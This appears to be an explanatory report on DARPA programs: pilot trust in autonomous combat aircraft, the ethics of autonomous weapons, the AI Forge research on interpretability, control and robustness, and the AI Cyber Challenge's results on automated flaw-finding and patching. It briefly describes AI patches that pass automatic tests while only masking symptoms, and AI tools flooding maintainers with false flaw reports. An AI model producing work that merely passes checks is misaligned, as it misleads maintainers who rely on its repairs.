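ACE aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibration means getting pilots to trust a system less if it is unreliable.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) measured pilots' trust in an AI that seemed to be flying their L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat actually carried out the AI's commands by hand. Nine pilots went through nine dogfight scenarios while working on a separate mission task. The researchers recorded how often the pilots switched the autonomy off, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working, then compared these measures with the pilots'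 own reports of trust.

People do not always act on the trust they report, so it is a good idea to watch their behavior. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) studied 17 military aviators in a simulator and found that their stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation.

But neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. Suppose two pilots each check their software once a minute, but one pilot's software makes a dangerous move every thousand hours and the other's makes one every hour. They show the same trust, but the second pilot trusts the software far too much. Highland and colleagues acknowledged this and left it to future work to separate appropriate trust from too much or too little. That also requires knowing how often the software fails, and the public results of the X-62A flights don't include a failure rate.

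The same caution applies to a later experiment that ACE partly funded. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, gave pilots a system that helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. The pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more, and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is a real benefit, but the added trust is beneficial only if the autonomy is trustworthy.

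Turek said DARPA's earlier research on explainable AI had found that people whose first experiences with a system went well tended to trust it too much, while those whose first experiences went badly trusted it too little. He suggested planning people's early encounters with a system so that they see a fair sample of what it can do.

### What Tompkins said about autonomy

Tompkins addressed these problems in September 2023, in her keynote at the University of South Florida's summit on autonomous warfare. *GNSI Tampa Summit 2* (Mahmoudian, 2023) summarizes the speech. Tompkins's main example was Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, one of the programs that had used outside ethical advisers. She said its machines worked with humans to "probe and push at crowds" and see how people reacted.

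She warned of an "unconscious bias towards everything looking like a threat," which autonomous systems could either reduce or amplify. A frightened soldier may shoot at a man running toward a checkpoint, while a robot can approach him and wait because this doesn't risk a soldier's life. But if the robot was trained on frightened soldiers' reports, it may label every running man a threat at every checkpoint where the army installs it.

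Tompkins also said that even humans cannot always agree on what is right and wrong in war. This is a serious problem for In the Moment, since a system cannot match the judgment of trusted people when those people disagree. Choosing whose judgment to follow is a decision about values, which DARPA's engineers cannot settle with a better algorithm.

### The objection to autonomous weapons

Some critics think autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they were reliable. Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the same summit that the central problem was the "removal of human agency in an inherently human endeavor." He was concerned about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, especially those designed to target people. He did not object on those grounds to drones under direct human control. The Red Cross wants governments to clarify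 the law on autonomous weapons and prohibit some of them.

Daniel Strand, an ethicist at the Air Force's Air War College, replied that no branch of the US military was about to let machines decide by themselves to kill, and that DARPA officials had told him the same. The Pentagon's formal policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it updated in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

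The "appropriate" level of human judgment depends partly on speed, and Kendall's argument for AI weakens the Pentagon's answer. He said that people could supervise an AI in combat, but that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose." An aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so he is probably right about dogfights. Human judgment then has to come earlier, when a commander decides where to send the aircraft and what it may attack. A commander can only do this responsibly with good evidence of how the aircraft will behave, which makes assurance research more important. This would not satisfy Horowitz, because the machine would still choose the person it kills.

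Other speakers worried that strict rules would put the United States at a disadvantage against countries without them. Horowitz answered that the law of armed conflict binds every state, whatever its rivals do.

### AI Forge and the money for autonomous weapons

In 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a research program with aims similar to AI Forward's. They consulted leading AI companies and more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and drew up 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability, control, and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means making a system's behavior understandable to the people who use it. Control means producing strong evidence that a model stays within set limits. Adversarial robustness means keeping a system reliable under deliberate attack, such as a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a school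 bus.

The plan calls for university teams to do the research with computing power and models on the scale of those at the leading companies. This is a sensible change from ANSR, which had treated the industry's large models as a poor fit for military needs. The military is likely to use such models, so researchers should study them directly. The plan also calls for a review of the challenges every six months, which suits the speed of AI development much better than a five-year program.

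Spending on autonomous weapons could grow much faster than this research. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $55 billion for the group, up from $225 million the year before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That is more than 240 times as much, and about 13 times what DARPA requested for all its work in fiscal 2023.

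At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating." He cited new threats and lessons from fighting in Iran, and said he expected the rules to change more often, in keeping with American values. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the department can loosen it without a vote in Congress, though the law of armed conflict would still apply.

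## What did the AI Cyber Challenge test, and what did it show?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a DARPA competition from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Its results are easier to judge than those of DARPA's deepfake or dogfighting programs because the organizers planted flaws and counted how many the systems found. In the final, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43.

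The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and help write. Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on it, and volunteers maintain much of it. Open-source projects long assumed that contributors meant well, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). Then in 2024, someone using the name "Jia Tan" tried to slip a backdoor into XZ Utils, a tool included in many versions of Linux.

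Most flaws are honest mistakes, but they still take time to repair because a maintainer has to understand the report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, known flaws pile up. Tompkins called the weakness of this infrastructure "a national security question at a huge level," as Goldman reported in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (2024). She said it had been clear that language models might help find such flaws automatically, and even fix them.

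### The rules

DARPA announced the contest at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2023, according to Vumetric's *DARPA, ARPA-H award $14m to 7 AIxCC semifinalists, with a catch* (2024). DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Seven semifinalists won $2 million each, and the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made their technology available to competitors.

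The rules prohibited human interaction with the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second. Finalists also had to release their systems as open-source software. AIxCC used real software projects. DARPA's earlier automated hacking contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, according to the winning AIxCC team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

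### How an entry works

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote *SoK*, the fullest study of the final. The group includes members of three finalist teams and of the company that organized the contest. They examined the code of all seven systems, which differed greatly in design but followed similar steps.

Take a hospital program that reserves space for a patient's name of up to 64 characters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker may be able to use the spill to take over the computer. An entry would deal with it roughly like this:

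1. It searches for the flaw. A language model reads the code for likely mistakes, while a fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of varied inputs, runs the program to see what breaks.
2. It confirms the flaw by producing an input that triggers it, such as a name of 100 characters.
3. A language model works out the cause and writes a patch, in this case a check on the length.
4. The system rebuilds the program, enters the long name again, and usually runs the project's own tests to see whether ordinary names still work. If a check fails, it tries another patch.

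Language models helped most where fuzzers are weak. Random changes to a file almost never produce a valid spreadsheet, so a fuzzer may never get past the code that rejects invalid ones. A model can read that code, learn the format and write a short program that produces valid spreadsheets with one dangerous cell.

A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Teams could also gain or lose up to seven points for how they grouped findings that belonged to the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and frequent wrong answers reduced a team's total. The organizers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

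### Why plant flaws?

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so the number a system finds doesn't reveal its success rate. Planting 63 flaws let the organizers calculate the share each system found. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, because a language model might have memorized published flaws and their fixes.

Requiring a patch made the test stricter. A language model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, and a tired reader may believe it. But anyone can run the program with the 100-character name to see whether it crashes, then run it again after the patch. The maintainer can therefore check the repair without trusting the AI that wrote it.

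### The results

Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. They worked on five projects, including the Linux kernel and SQLite, a widely used database. According to DARPA (2024), together they found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 59 semifinal challenges, which fits the percentages the agency later published.

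The final followed in August 2025, months after Tompkins left DARPA. The agency announced the results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 | 54 |
| Patched | 15 | 43 |
| Found, as a share of planted | 37% | 86% |
| Patched, as a share of planted | 25% | 68% |
| Patched, as a share of found | 68% | 80% |

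The systems patched 68 percent of all the flaws planted in the final, but DARPA's announcement describes that figure as a share of the flaws identified. They patched 80 percent of the flaws they found, so the announcement understates the result. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which is why older accounts give lower rates.

These totals combine the results of all the systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. A hospital that installed a single system should expect it to find fewer flaws.

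The finalists' systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, with patches for 12. On either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found (61 or 48 percent) than of the planted ones. By DARPA's count, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws they found in C programs.

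### Time, cost and the winners

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Each successful task cost an average of about $152, which Kathleen Fisher called "super, super cheap" on a DARPA podcast. A successful task could be a patch, an input that triggered a flaw, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a correct grouping of findings, so the $152 isn't the average cost of repairing a flaw.

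According to DARPA's slides, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models. They repaired 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which gives a rough upper figure of about $6,600 per flaw. That is too high for a single system, since several teams often repaired the same flaw, but it also leaves out the cost of building the systems. Even so, $6,600 would be a reasonable price for repairing a serious flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use.

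Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits had 219.4, and Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the United States and South Korea, had 210.7.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. The final lasted about 143 hours, and Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout. The next two systems slowed sharply partway through, probably after one project, the network analyzer Wireshark, filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Another team's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Theori would have finished second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

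DARPA had asked for AI that operates reliably, and these failures show that this takes more than technical reasoning. A system that can reason about an obscure memory error is still useless if it stops when the disk is full and nobody is allowed to restart it.

### How hard was the test?

Existing tools could handle about half of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63. When they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, the inputs that triggered the flaws, it correctly patched 33. The competition systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed and patched 16 that neither Claude Code nor a second simple tool could patch.

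Some of the planted flaws were also easier to locate than natural ones. In many challenges, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program. Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed were in these challenges. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. A few flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag," and a system only had to delete these backdoors.

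The organizers also helped by supplying every scored project with harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test. Writing a good harness takes skill, and many real projects don't have one.

A patch can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. When experts read Claude Code's patches by hand, they rejected 20 of the 53 that had passed. Some wrong patches treated only the symptom. For example, a tool might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges. Among the more accurate competition systems, 16 to 21 percent of patches were wrong.

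In the hospital program, for example, a patch that rejects every name longer than 64 characters will stop the crash, and it will pass the tests if they contain only short names. But it will also reject patients with long names.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex real flaws for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* and got few complete repairs. Current models probably do better on typical flaws, because both models have since been superseded and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, but a maintainer still needs to read the patch.

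AIxCC is good evidence that AI can do useful work unsupervised when a computer can check most of the result, but it is much weaker evidence about AI in combat. A maintainer can test a software repair in minutes, repeat the test as often as necessary, and remove the patch if it causes trouble, while a commander can't rerun an attack to find out whether a man at a checkpoint was armed. DARPA's researchers on battlefield triage had no correct answers to score against, and a better patching system would not supply them.

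### What if the flaws disappeared?

Tompkins saw the contest as part of DARPA's answer to the misuse of AI, and she brought it up in her interview with AFCEA right after warning about that misuse. The contest addresses attacks on software but not the economic damage she feared. She wanted troops protected from cyberattacks, even attacks on their personal bank accounts.

Tompkins spoke at DEF CON on 9 August 2024, during the semifinal. DARPA (2024) announced her talk as "If Existing Cyber Vulnerabilities Magically Disappeared Overnight, What Would Be Next?" Renee Wegrzyn, the director of ARPA-H, and Peiter Zatko, DARPA's chief information officer and a well-known hacker, were to join her on stage. According to the abstract, reproduced in TheTVDB's entry, the audience was to imagine that critical infrastructure was "safe and secure" for the time being, and then say what would come next.

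"For the time being" matters because programmers would soon add new flaws. Attackers would also put more effort into deceiving people. "Jia Tan" got a backdoor into XZ Utils by becoming a trusted contributor, without needing to find an existing flaw. AIxCC's systems could remove a backdoor once they had found it, but they could not determine which volunteers a project should trust.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

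By late 2026, AI was finding flaws much faster than maintainers were fixing them. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. The project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's public record listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the findings reported to them.

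The gap between findings and fixes was also growing. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes after the start of September, according to a review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Most of the findings are still unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. The company said human checking was the bottleneck.

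The public record also omits many repairs. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Volunteers with day jobs lack the paid engineers that large companies can assign to handle large numbers of reports.

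False reports make this worse. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that was one of the test projects in the AIxCC final. By early November, he had analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he received through Glasswing. Poireault reported that 19 were not security flaws and that Stenberg had confirmed six as minor flaws.

AIxCC's rules would have penalized such errors too lightly. A system that was right only 40 percent of the time on a challenge lost just 13 percent of its points there. At that accuracy, a maintainer has to read three false reports for every two real ones and may stop reading them.

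### Are the winning tools in use?

Four of the seven finalists released their systems on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built the technology into real infrastructure software. There is little public evidence that maintainers now use the tools routinely.

Zhang and colleagues describe some of the obstacles. The systems ran on clusters of cloud computers, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small project may have one machine and almost no money. Maintainers would also have to pay for access to language models and connect the systems to their own software. A Georgia Tech project called OSS-CRS aims to make this easier by giving the systems a common way to work with open-source projects.

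General-purpose models have also improved so much since the final that a maintainer may not need one of these elaborate systems to find flaws. The systems' checks on flaws and patches are worth adopting first. Stenberg could deal with 45 reports much faster if each one included an input that triggered the flaw and a patch that had passed curl's own tests.
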